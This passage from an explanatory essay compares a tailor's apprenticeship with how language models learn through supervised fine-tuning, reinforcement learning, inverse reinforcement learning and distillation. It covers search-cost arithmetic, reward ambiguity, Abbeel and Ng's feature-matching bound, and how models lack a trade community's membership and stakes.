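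After SFT, the search time grows in proportion to W × L^K. After RL that rewards reaching the target quickly, it grows in proportion to W × K. With three branches, three stages and five links, those expressions come to 375 and 9. A real language model is much more complicated, and its demonstrations often include some corrections. Wei and Kim also proved that a new model can learn to turn back efficiently through supervised training on the RL model's routes, which include wrong turns and recoveries. The problem is therefore flawless demonstrations more than learning from demonstrations, and an apprentice can likewise learn something useful from watching the master occasionally spoil a sleeve and then save it.

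### Working out what the expert wants

An apprentice who knows what the master is trying to achieve can pursue the same aim in situations the master never demonstrated. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a mathematical version of this called inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make an expert's behaviour the best choice. This is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the task is to find behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.

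Inferring rewards from demonstrations is attractive because people can often describe what they want but can't write a formula for it, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes, citing Abbeel and Ng. In one application, researchers used pilots' demonstrations to infer rewards for an autonomous helicopter, which then flew much better.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out that if every outcome has a reward of zero, anything the expert does is optimal. Less trivial ambiguities remain after ruling that out. Suppose a tailor chooses a way of cutting that uses two metres of cloth and 30 minutes over one that uses three metres and 40 minutes. The tailor may want to save cloth, time or both. If the tailor then spends an extra 20 minutes to save a metre, we learn that they value a metre at more than 20 minutes, but we don't know whether they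 value it at 25 minutes or 200. And if tailors sometimes choose badly, a choice may not reflect their aims.

Abbeel and Ng found a way round this in 2004, in a paper called *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as cloth and time, with unknown weights w. Let μ be the list of average totals for those features. Then

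|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖

If the learner's averages are close to the expert's, the learner earns nearly the same reward as the expert for any weights that aren't enormous. For example, if an apprentice and a master use the same amount of cloth and time, they do equally well by the master's standards, whether the master cares about thrift or speed.

The learner can therefore match the master's results without finding out what the master values, which matters when circumstances change. If cloth became very cheap, a master who values a metre at 25 minutes might start cutting faster and wasting more, while one who values it at 200 might not. An apprentice can't tell from the matched averages how the master would respond.

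### Membership, a stake and a known master

Much of what Lave and Wenger described has no clear counterpart in training. *Situating learning in CoPs* (2015) reproduces a text in which Lave describes learning as happening to whole people as they take part in a community. A tailor's apprentice expects to become a tailor and perhaps to train others. Customers, fellow apprentices and the master all react to the work, so the apprentice learns the trade's standards while joining the people who hold them.

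A model may adopt some of those standards. If Marks and colleagues are right about personas, a model trained on a great deal of writing by conscientious tailors, doctors and programmers can take on the character of one. But it would be simulating a member of the trade, and no community has admitted it or could expel it.

Apprentices also have a stake in the work, since a reputation for crooked seams could lose them their living. RL attaches consequences to a model's output, but only as scores that change its parameters during training. After release, the model works for real users, but its parameters usually stay fixed. Its mistakes may do the user or the developer serious harm, but the model learns nothing from them unless developers later train on them.

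Finally, an apprentice knows the master. Over several years they see what the master does when cloth runs short, when a customer can't tell good work from bad, and when nobody else is looking. Keeping to the standard in these cases requires some sacrifice, so they show whether the master values good work or only has the manner of someone who does. On-policy distillation gives the student one consistent teacher, but the student learns only the probability that teacher assigns to each token, on prompts the developers selected. SFT often mixes many demonstrators, and the student sees how they act under pressure only if the developers include such cases in the data.
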